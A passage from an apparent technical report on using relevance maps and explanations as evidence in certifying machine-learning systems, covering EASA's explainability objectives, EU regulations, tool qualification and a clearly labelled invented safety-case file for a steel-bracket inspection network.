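Engineers and authorities need explanations however autonomous the system is, and how much explanation they need depends mainly on how serious a failure would be. Users' needs depend on how much the system does by itself.

| Level | EASA's example | Explanation for the user |
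|---|---|---|
| 1A: augments what a person perceives | Visual detection of other aircraft, shown in the cockpit | Nothing beyond existing rules for displays |
| 1B: helps a person decide | An assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to support the person's decision |
| 2A: cooperates, with tasks divided in advance | Automatic configuration for the approach | Enough to cooperate, without overloading the user |
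| 2B: collaborates and shares strategies | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate towards a common goal |
| 3A: acts independently, but a person can override it | One person managing several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B: fully autonomous | A flight with no human user | None |

Heatmaps are an obvious way to explain a network that finds other aircraft in a camera image. At Level 1A, the engineers who developed the network would need them, but the pilots wouldn't.

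### Learning assurance comes first

According to EASA, confidence in a model should come before explanation. Its source should be learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model's data, training and performance. Issue 02 states that without this confidence, "AI explainability is impractical". Papers on industrial AI often reverse this order and use a convincing map as a reason for confidence in the model.

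EASA developed the idea with the company Daedalean in two projects called CoDANN. Their development cycle includes training the model, verifying it, converting it into the version that will run on the aircraft, and verifying that version too. During conversion, engineers may have to round the network's weights or remove some of them to fit the aircraft's computer, in which case a relevance map of the original network explains a different model from the one that flies. An applicant should therefore state which version a map explains, and preferably compute the map on the version that flies.

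EASA also expects explanations to support learning assurance, because that process may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network. But an explanation can't make up for missing test data. Suppose a team has 10,000 photographs of runways, all taken in dry weather. A faithful map can show that the network finds a runway by its painted edges, but the team would need more photographs to test whether the network still finds those edges on a wet runway at dusk.

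### Choosing and documenting a method

Three objectives cover the choice of explanation methods during development. Under EXP-01, the applicant lists everyone who will need explanations, other than the users, together with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each group needs, and under EXP-03, it identifies and documents methods that meet those needs.

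For EXP-02, EASA expects explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect any bias left in the model, and support the absence of unintended behaviours. A faithful relevance map directly addresses the first goal. It can help detect a bias with a visible location, as with the source tags on the horse photographs, but may miss one without a location, such as a blurred background. It can't establish the absence of unintended behaviours, because it covers only one input.

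For EXP-03, Issue 02 distinguishes explanations of the whole model from explanations of a single output. Methods for the whole model include finding inputs that most strongly activate a particular neuron and visualizing the network's filters. Methods for a single output include local approximations, visualizations of the network's activations, and saliency maps (another name for relevance maps). EASA takes these examples from the second CoDANN report and calls them illustrative because they apply particularly to convolutional networks that process images. It expects the list to change as research and standards progress.

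An applicant therefore can't cite EXP-03 as evidence that EASA accepts Grad-CAM or any other method. The objective requires the methods to meet the stated needs, but it doesn't require a particular test of whether they do. In the wafer-map study, Grad-CAM did little better than a random ranking on well-trained networks. If a company documented Grad-CAM for a similar network, the problem might go unnoticed unless the authority asked how the company knew the maps were faithful.

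The other six development objectives barely involve relevance maps. Under EXP-04, the system should indicate its confidence in each output. EXP-05 to EXP-07 cover monitoring whether the inputs stay within the conditions the applicant designed the model for, and whether the model's outputs and confidence stay within their specified limits. The input check has to consider both the range of each input and the distribution of the inputs. For example, if two redundant sensors normally agree, readings of 1 and 0 should raise a warning even if each is within range.

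EXP-08 and EXP-09 cover recording. After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. If they have the exact version of the model, they can compute relevance maps for the recorded inputs. They can also change an input and rerun the model, which would answer many of their questions more directly.

### A valid explanation, with no stated test

For explanations to users, EASA proposes five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

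An explanation is relevant if it lets the user judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. Issue 02 suggests including the goal of the decision, the context and assumptions behind the training, the weight given to each factor, the elements of the situation the system considered, any trade-offs between safety and cost, and the sources of the data. A relevance map can supply only the weights and some of the elements considered.

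The level of abstraction is the amount of detail in an explanation. Experienced users may need less detail than novices, and everyone needs a short explanation when time is short. Timeliness is about when the explanation appears. For example, a system that can lower the undercarriage by itself should tell the crew before it does so, because the aircraft will handle differently. In some time-critical situations, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision until afterwards. These attributes also limit the choice of method, since a mechanic could wait several seconds for a KernelSHAP map but a pilot about to land could not.

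Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that the explanation specified for each relevant output is valid. Issue 02 does not elaborate on this objective. Validity is the only one of the five attributes for which EASA gives no anticipated means of compliance, although it states that the objectives and means of compliance develop all five.

"Validity" could mean that an explanation reflects the model's actual reasons or that what it says about the world is true. (Madsen and colleagues use the term differently, for a condition on how a model's developers prepared it for changed inputs.) Suppose an assistant recommends diverting to airport B and gives fog at airport A as the reason. If the model chose B because it is closer, the explanation is unfaithful, even if A is foggy. If the model relied on an outdated report of fog, the explanation is faithful, but there may be no fog. The crew needs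 to know about both kinds of error.

The more natural reading of EXP-17 seems to be that explanations should be faithful, since EASA describes operational explainability as information on how the system came to its results. It would then be up to the applicant to propose a test of faithfulness, such as a deletion test with realistic fill values.

EASA is more specific about surrogate models, which are fast machine-learning models that stand in for slow physics simulations. In Issue 02, EASA asks the applicant to record the simulation's accuracy, so that the surrogate's own accuracy can be checked, and to document and reduce the extra uncertainty the surrogate adds. A post-hoc explanation approximates a model much as a surrogate approximates a simulation. EASA doesn't make this comparison, but applying the same two requests to explanations would give EXP-17 some of the content it lacks.

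### Explanations that should not raise trust

EASA treats explanation as only one of several influences on a user's trust. Others include the system's maturity, the user's past experience with it, how predictable its decisions are, and the assurance work behind it. In Issue 02, EASA also cautions that not every explanation will increase trust, for example one that warns the user of a malfunction.

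In that example, lower trust is the right result, and Jacovi, Miller and colleagues would call it warranted distrust. But some suggestions in Issue 02 aim only to increase trust. One is to explain a decision afterwards to reinforce trust. Another passage notes that users with low trust might ask for more detail, which could help them accept the decision. This could be dangerous, because in several of the user studies in the previous section, explanations also led people to accept wrong advice.

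EASA (2026) gives a more balanced account in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. Explanations appear under the human role, alongside alerts, training and the ability to override the system. The questions about validation evidence, data and robustness appear under other headings and don't mention explanations, so an applicant who offered heatmaps as evidence of robustness would not be answering the robustness questions.

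The same paper discusses AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their work, rather than systems aboard an aircraft. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that people can rely on it. If an organisation relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

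Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides, lists support for visual inspection in aircraft maintenance among the uses of AI. A heatmap could make it harder to claim that a mechanic verifies such a tool independently. In the simulated chocolate factory, people who saw a misplaced box spent less time searching the rest of the mould. A mechanic who looks mainly at the highlighted part of a turbine blade is partly relying on the tool, even if the procedure calls the inspection a full check. An organisation could keep the check independent by having the mechanic record a verdict before seeing the heatmap.

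### From guidance to binding rules

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The work is based on Issue 02, according to EASA's terms of reference.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation was due to last three months, and it closed in March 2026. On 10 September 2026, EASA's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

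Explainability remains part of the proposal. In Halldale's article on it, *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says operational explainability and human-centred design are key to ensuring that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. Waller's slides, which invite comments on the proposal, show EASA moving material on users' interaction with AI into the EXP group of objectives, and material on over-reliance from ethics to human factors. None of these descriptions mentions a test of whether an explanation is valid, so the gap under EXP-17 may well remain.

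EASA also told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and that systems could not continue learning in operation. Developers would train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled process. Keeping the weights fixed between updates makes relevance maps easier to assess, because each map describes one set of weights. But the maps would need new tests after each update, since retraining can change them, as it did in the engine-life study.

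The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter in the same article. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Adding relevance maps to a neural network wouldn't meet this requirement, since models that process their inputs quite differently can have the same map. Taken literally, the requirement would keep most neural networks out of the cockpit, whereas EASA's approach would allow some, with limits on their function and operating conditions. The association is right that opaque models should be held to no lower standard than other equipment, but measuring their performance in defined conditions seems a better way to do this than using a heatmap.

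EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a course of action by trial and error. A relevance map of one output seems less useful for reinforcement learning, because the reason for an action may be what it makes possible several steps later.

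### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators often state what an applicant has to achieve and leave the detailed engineering process to an industry standard. A joint working group of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States has been drafting such a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for machine learning in aviation. The draft covers models that are trained on labelled examples (supervised learning) and do not adapt in service, and it limits how critical the model's function can be. In August 2025 the group was aiming for publication in June 2026. A regulator would still have to accept the published standard before it could serve as a means of compliance.

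The draft relies on the model's performance to show safety. Showing that an error is rare takes a lot of data. For example, to be 95% confident that a network misses fewer than 1 runway in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 independent test images with no misses. The images must also represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. Relevance maps can't reduce the number of images needed, because even a correct map shows only what the network used in one image, not how often the network fails. They could still save time earlier in the project. If a map shows that the network relies on a building beside the runway, the team can correct the data before collecting 30,000 test images.

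### Laws and standards outside aviation

Factories and process plants come under more general rules. The table compares the main texts with EASA's paper. None of them requires a test of faithfulness.

| Text | Requires an explanation? | Requires it to be faithful? | Requires a test of faithfulness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Expects one at most levels, but is not binding | Expects a "valid" one, without defining the word | No |
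| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Requires enough information to interpret the output | Not explicitly | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | In some cases, where relevant | Not explicitly | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | No, it offers guidance | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | No, it is informative | No | No |

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main obligations on high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI safety components of products and of critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close is likely to qualify. A classifier that only decides which silicon chips to scrap probably isn't a safety component, so most wafer inspection would fall outside these obligations.

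Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The qualification suggests that a system without this capacity can still comply if users can interpret its output in some other way.

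Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid to interpreting the output, so a relevance map could form part of the oversight. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A manufacturer that adds relevance maps therefore has reason to check whether they increase this tendency.

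Neither article mentions faithfulness. One could reasonably argue that they imply it, because a map that misrepresents the model doesn't help anyone interpret its output correctly, but this leaves open how faithful a map would have to be and who would measure it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. It was written for cases such as loans and job applications, and would not help a plant operator who wants to know why an alarm went off.

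The Act originally applied Articles 13 and 14 from 2 August 2026 to uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2027 to safety components of regulated products. In November 2025, as part of the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Omnibus has since amended the Act, so manufacturers' deadlines are those in the amended text.

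Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act affect aviation indirectly. Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those two articles, into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to those requirements. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore encounter them mainly in the form EASA gives them.

The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring an explanation in everyday language. The requirement covers machines whose behaviour evolves through learning and that operate with some autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". A robot arm could display a short message, such as "stopping because a person is in the work area". A heatmap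 over the camera image would be harder to read and might not explain what the arm is doing or why. A clear message could still be wrong if it came from a fixed template instead of the model's actual reason for stopping.

The regulation also requires certain software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, so that authorities can check whether the machine complies. Like the records covered by EASA's objectives, these records can help investigators reconstruct what happened without any explanation method. The regulation is somewhat unclear about whether a network that stopped learning before delivery counts as evolving. A manufacturer of inspection robots would need to settle this early, because it also affects whether an outside body must assess the machine.

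ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a technical specification on explainability, describes what different groups want from explanations and which methods might serve them at each stage of a system's life. A company could use it to prepare the lists of stakeholders and methods that EASA requests in EXP-01 to EXP-03. The company would still have to show that its chosen method works on its own model.

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It includes transparency and explainability among the properties that affect the risk of using AI, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a planned multi-part specification, is meant to provide those requirements. It was still a draft in 2025, so engineers could not yet treat it as a settled basis for approval.

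TR 5469 also covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. In a steelworks, for instance, a model could recommend furnace settings while an ordinary temperature switch cuts the power at a fixed limit. Engineers can assess the switch by established methods, so the furnace's protection against overheating doesn't depend on anyone explaining the model. A relevance map may still help the operators decide whether to follow the model's recommendations.

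## What an evidence file for certification would contain

EASA's guidance states objectives but doesn't specify the tools or methods for meeting them, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, by Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), points out. An applicant who wants to use relevance maps as evidence therefore has to argue that they are good evidence. Companies usually set out such arguments in an assurance case, which is called a safety case when the subject is safety. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

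### Claims, arguments, evidence and rebuttals

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this inspection station releases at most one cracked bracket a year". The applicant splits it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. In the argument, the applicant explains why the smaller claims together justify the larger one.

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. It has six stages, which are defining the scope, setting safety requirements for the model, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 documents and other items that the method produces.

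A good case also includes the objections to it, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines three types. Suppose a team argues that its model recognises cracks because the heatmaps cover them:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false. For example, the model still rejects a bracket after an engineer replaces the crack with clean metal.
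- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. For example, the heatmaps look the same after an engineer randomises the model's last layer.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that the claim follows. For example, all the heatmaps come from photographs taken under one lamp, and the factory uses three.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching systematically for defeaters, partly because people who build a case for a system tend to favour evidence that supports it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasoning, assumptions and possible impact of each defeater, especially one that the team dismisses. These steps matter more for heatmaps than for most evidence, because people can easily accept a red patch over a crack without questioning it.

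### A published argument that uses relevance scores

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) shows where relevance scores might fit in a safety case. Its network predicts whether a patient in intensive care will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The network distinguished ready from unready patients much better than simpler models did, with an AUC of 0.923 compared with 0.827 for logistic regression (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

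The researchers calculated the relevance of each input with DeepLIFT and averaged it over the data set. The patient's level of sedation ranked highest, followed by the oxygen setting, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. These results matched medical literature and clinicians' opinions, and the researchers used them to support the claim "valid clinical association demonstrated".

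In the diagram, this claim depends on two others: that DeepLIFT was a reasonable choice, and that clinical evidence supports the scores. The reasons for choosing DeepLIFT are general, such as its ability to cope with flat regions of a model's output. The paper reports no test of whether the scores predict how this particular network behaves, so the evidence mainly shows that the scores are plausible. The reference input combines the lowest value of every input in the data, including heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen, so it probably resembles no real patient. As the bearing example showed, such a reference can change which input ranks first.

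Jia and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack agreed measures for evaluating explanations. They conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves" to assure safety, and that clinical trials will often also be needed. They could narrow the gap in their argument fairly easily by setting the sedation level to a typical value for each patient, doing the same separately with ethnicity, and comparing how far each change moves the prediction.

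### How much depends on the map

The amount of evidence a map needs depends on what would happen if it were wrong.

| Use of the map | Example | Consequence of a wrong map |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults during development | A heatmap leads an engineer to test whether a serial number affects the model | The engineer wastes time or misses a fault that later tests may still catch |
| Supporting an operator | An inspector sees a heatmap before deciding whether to release a part | The inspector may release a cracked part |
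| Replacing another check | A team cancels a set of tests because the heatmaps look right | Nobody may look for the fault again |

A team that uses maps only to find faults needs little evidence about the maps themselves, because it will test each suspected fault directly. Maps for operators need evidence about how people interpret them, as well as evidence about the model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest having experts evaluate explanations, for instance by showing clinicians a map of a retina without the diagnosis to see whether they can interpret it. This is a good way to test whether a map is readable, but it doesn't show whether the map is faithful to the model.

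Displaying a map can also create hazards. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for diagnosing prostate cancer in which a new hazard was found only after deployment. The system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue on its map. A test of its classifications would count this as a success.

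### Tool qualification

EASA suggests qualifying AI-based tools whose output nobody verifies. Qualification is already an established procedure in aircraft software development. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a team must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if nobody verifies the tool's output. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a paper from a forum on aeronautical software, adds that a tool needs no qualification if the team doesn't use it to show compliance. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes a passage of DO-178C which says that qualification should provide at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces.

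DO-330, a companion standard, sets out how to qualify a tool. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, describes five qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, which DO-178C assigns by three criteria. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software. Criterion 2 covers tools that might miss an error and whose results the team also uses to justify dropping other work. These tools need TQL-4 if the software is at one of the two most critical levels, and TQL-5 otherwise. Criterion 3 covers tools that might miss an error but for which the team takes credit only for what the tool checks directly. These tools always need TQL-5.

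Suppose a team plans to test a runway detector on 5,000 photographs with different buildings beside the runway, then cancels the test because the detector's heatmaps never highlight buildings. This seems to fall under criterion 2, because the team is using maps of individual outputs to avoid measuring the detector's accuracy. At TQL-4, the heatmap tool's developer would have to describe all its functions, give details of its architecture and verify that it meets its requirements. The team would write its own operational requirements for the tool and check that they are complete enough for the credit the team wants.

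The operational requirements would be the hardest part. A relevant requirement would be "reveals reliance on a building in at least 99% of detectors that have it". "Calculates Integrated Gradients with 300 points" would be the wrong one, because a program can do this perfectly and still miss the detector's reliance on buildings. The team could test the first requirement with planted shortcuts, but results like those of Zhou and colleagues make it doubtful that current methods would pass. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA will not initially accept machine learning at the two most critical levels. Most explanation tools would therefore need only TQL-5 at first, but the team would still have to decide what the tool must detect.

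Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools* that a team can avoid qualifying a tool by verifying its output. If a heatmap highlights a building, an engineer can verify it by editing the building out of the image and running the detector again. But if the heatmaps don't highlight buildings, verifying that the detector ignores them would require the tests the team wanted to cancel.

DO-330 can also apply outside aviation if an industry defines its own criteria and levels. But software that displays heatmaps to a pilot or inspector during operation is part of the delivered system, so it would have to meet the requirements for that system.

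### An illustrative file for a surface-inspection model

The following file and its results are invented. A factory photographs steel brackets, and a network labels each one as good, cracked, scratched or stained. Cracked brackets can break in use. The team makes heatmaps with Integrated Gradients, using a photograph of a good bracket as the reference input.

The team states its claim in the file: "When this version of the network labels a bracket as defective under one of the three approved lamps, the heatmap identifies pixels that the label depends on." The claim does not cover whether the network finds every crack, which needs separate tests on a large sample of cracked brackets. It also does not cover whether the network uses the crack itself. The team tests that by editing photographs, replacing cracks with clean metal and adding cracks to good brackets.

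Before running any tests, the team chooses clean metal from an aligned photograph of a good bracket as the fill value, since an undamaged bracket would have clean metal there. The team signs and dates this choice, because someone who had already seen the results could pick the fill value that favoured the maps. It also pastes patches of clean metal onto photographs of good brackets to check that the joins don't trigger a rejection.

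**Deletion and insertion.** The team runs both tests separately for each type of defect and compares the maps with the average of 20 random pixel orders. With the same fill value, random orders give the same average for deletion and insertion, so one column covers both. A third ranking, the difference image, orders pixels by how much the photograph differs from the good bracket, without using the network.

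| Defect | Map, deletion (lower is better) | Map, insertion (higher is better) | Random order | Difference image, deletion | Map, deletion with blur | Random order with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Scratch | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Stain | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The maps do far better than random orders with clean metal, but for cracks they barely beat the difference image. This is a serious undermining defeater because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the photograph and the reference, so it would tend to highlight a crack whatever the network had learned. The team has to answer it with the randomisation test and planted shortcuts.

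**A second fill value.** The team repeats the deletion test, this time filling deleted regions from a blurred copy of the photograph, because the ranking of methods in the wafer study changed with the fill value. The maps still do well for cracks and scratches, but for stains they do hardly better than random deletion orders. The team finds that the network recognises most stains even when the whole photograph is blurred, so no deletion order could have done well. It records that the evidence for stains depends on a single fill value.

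For the randomisation test, the team replaces the last layer's weights with random ones, then the whole network's, and compares the resulting maps with the originals, keeping the sign of each relevance value. It also compares the "crack" and "stain" maps for the same photograph. A failure would rule out the method, but the team would treat a pass as only weak evidence that the maps are faithful.

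**Planted shortcuts.** The team adds an artificial scratch and a pen mark to photographs of good brackets, varying each independently. It trains some networks on labels that depend only on the scratch and others on labels that depend only on the mark. A useful map should highlight whichever one the network uses, while the difference image always highlights both. The team also trains networks to rely on slight changes in brightness. If the maps don't reveal this reliance, the team records that they are no evidence against a lighting shortcut and tests the real network under all three lamps.

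**Training runs.** The team trains the network five times from different random seeds and reports how well the maps agree, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend for engine-life models. Where the maps disagree, the team tests each network's maps on the other networks to find out whether the networks really use different pixels. The file's claim covers only the network that the factory installs.

**The compressed network.** The processor in the factory's camera runs a compressed version of the network with rounded weights. For a similar case, Paterson and colleagues recommend repeating the verification on the final hardware, because rounding may reduce performance. The software in such devices often can't calculate gradients, so the team makes its maps with the original network. It then runs the deletion tests on the camera's processor to check that the maps also predict the compressed network's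 behaviour.

**Monitoring.** Paterson and colleagues distinguish checking the model's performance during use from reviewing wider changes that might make the original requirements unsuitable. For the bracket factory, the performance checks could include a regular second inspection of some accepted brackets, and the reviews could cover a new steel supplier or a new use for the brackets. The team repeats the map tests after any retraining, change of compression software, or replacement of a lamp or lens with a different type. It also repeats them if inspectors find a new kind of defect or several heatmaps that miss a confirmed crack. Jia and colleagues likewise advise generating explanations again whenever developers update a model.

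### How many maps to test

Average deletion areas don't show how often individual maps are badly wrong, so the team needs a rule for passing or failing each map. For cracks, a map could pass if replacing its top-ranked 2% of pixels with clean metal makes the compressed network accept the bracket.

If a proportion *p* of all maps would fail, the probability that *n* independent maps all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, this probability must be at most 0.05:

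*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01, the result is 298.1, so the team needs 299 passes and no failures to show that fewer than 1% of maps fail. For *p* = 0.001, it needs 2,995. If one map fails, the team can't replace it with another. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 maps to show a failure rate below 1%, and the team has to choose that plan before testing.

The test will also usually end in failure if the true failure rate is only slightly below the limit. If 0.5% of maps fail, which is half the allowed rate, the chance that 299 in a row pass is only 22%. At a true rate of 0.1%, it is 74%.

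These figures apply to one type of defect. To be 95% confident about cracks, scratches and stains together, the team could test each at 98.3% confidence, which takes 408 maps per type, or 1,224 in all.

The maps must also be independent and come from the conditions the claim covers. Ten photographs of the same crack do not count as ten cases. If all the cracked brackets come from two batches of steel, the sample may be little better than two independent cases. Artificial cracks can enlarge the sample, but the result then applies only to artificial cracks.

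### Where the pass threshold comes from

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the harm a bad map could cause. Paterson and colleagues show how to derive such a number for a car that has to detect stop signs. They start by deciding how many missed signs would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car meets, how many video frames it has of each, and how much distance it needs to brake. They conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. A car with worse brakes or a slower camera would need a different requirement.

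The same reasoning works for heatmaps. Suppose the factory makes a million brackets a year, of which 1,000 are cracked, and the network rejects 990 of these. An inspector looks at every rejected bracket with its heatmap and may release it. If the heatmap misses the crack, the inspector releases the bracket half the time, which is close to the error rate with misplaced boxes in the chocolate experiment. If a proportion *m* of heatmaps miss the crack, the number of cracked brackets released in this way is

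990 × *m* × 0.5

If the hazard analysis allows one such release a year, *m* must be no more than about 0.2%, and demonstrating this takes 1,497 passes. In a factory with the same network and heatmaps but where the inspector can't release rejected brackets, the heatmaps can't cause any releases, so this hazard sets no limit on *m*.

The definition of a failure has also changed. A heatmap that faithfully shows the network relying on glare instead of the crack would pass the deletion test, but here it counts as a failure. A standard therefore can't usefully set one failure rate for every application. A universal limit on the deletion area would be even less meaningful, because the area also depends on the size of the defect and the network's confidence.

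The calculation also shows a limit of the heatmaps. The network accepts ten cracked brackets a year, and nobody looks at their heatmaps. To accept fewer cracked brackets, the factory needs a better network or another inspection.

### Whether maps deserve any credit

Some would leave relevance maps out of certification and rely on performance, robustness and monitoring. AMLAS comes close to this. Paterson and colleagues expect at least performance and robustness requirements, and none of the 34 items in the 2021 guidance is specifically an explanation of the model. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) similarly observes that existing arguments for numerical safety targets focus mainly on statistical testing.

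Collins Aerospace recently followed this approach for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on how to show compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company's initial submission covered the network's design, operating conditions and training, and included test results showing that it met its requirements. Their list of its contents doesn't mention explanations. However, the function was a deliberately easy first case, because it only gives advice and a failure would have minor consequences.

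There are good arguments for this position. If a network passes enough representative tests, its failure rate is low whatever pixels it uses. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) stresses that a model can meet other goals, such as reliability, without being explainable, and that the benefits of explanations still need to be proven in practice. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) questions the assumption that clinicians have the technical expertise to examine a model through its explanations. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) accepts that explanations could give authorities confidence, but reports that methods for proving an explanation correct were "still lacking". The tests in the bracket file partly fill that gap, but they take considerable effort.

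The main reply is that maps can reveal faults that the test data miss, such as the horse classifier's reliance on source tags and the product-photograph detector's reliance on fine detail. Robustness tests can find such faults, but only if someone thinks of the right change to test. Paterson and colleagues' list for the stop-sign example includes rain, fog, glare, poor light and damaged signs. Experts would probably never have added a source tag in the lower left corner to such a list, but a heatmap revealed that the horse classifier relied on one.

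*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a form of argument that suits these discoveries. The developer reports an observed failure, tests competing explanations, removes the cause and verifies the repair. A heatmap can suggest one of the explanations, but the supporting evidence is the experiment that confirmed the cause and the new tests of the repaired model. The case would therefore be just as strong if the heatmap had pointed to the right cause by chance.

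It is harder to decide what credit a team deserves when it searches the heatmaps and finds nothing. Planted shortcuts offer a way to estimate this. Suppose engineers think there is a 20% chance that their network relies on some visible mark. Reviewers find 18 of 20 planted marks by looking at heatmaps, and follow-up tests dismiss every false alarm. If the reviewers then find nothing in the real network, the chance that it relies on such a mark falls to

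(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If the reviewers had found only 6 of the 20 planted marks, the chance would fall only to 15%. Even the better result is uncertain, because with 20 trials their true detection rate could be as low as 68%, which would leave a chance of about 7%. The calculation also applies only to marks like the planted ones. It therefore seems reasonable to count a well-tested search as some evidence against visible shortcuts, but not as evidence about the network's failure rate.
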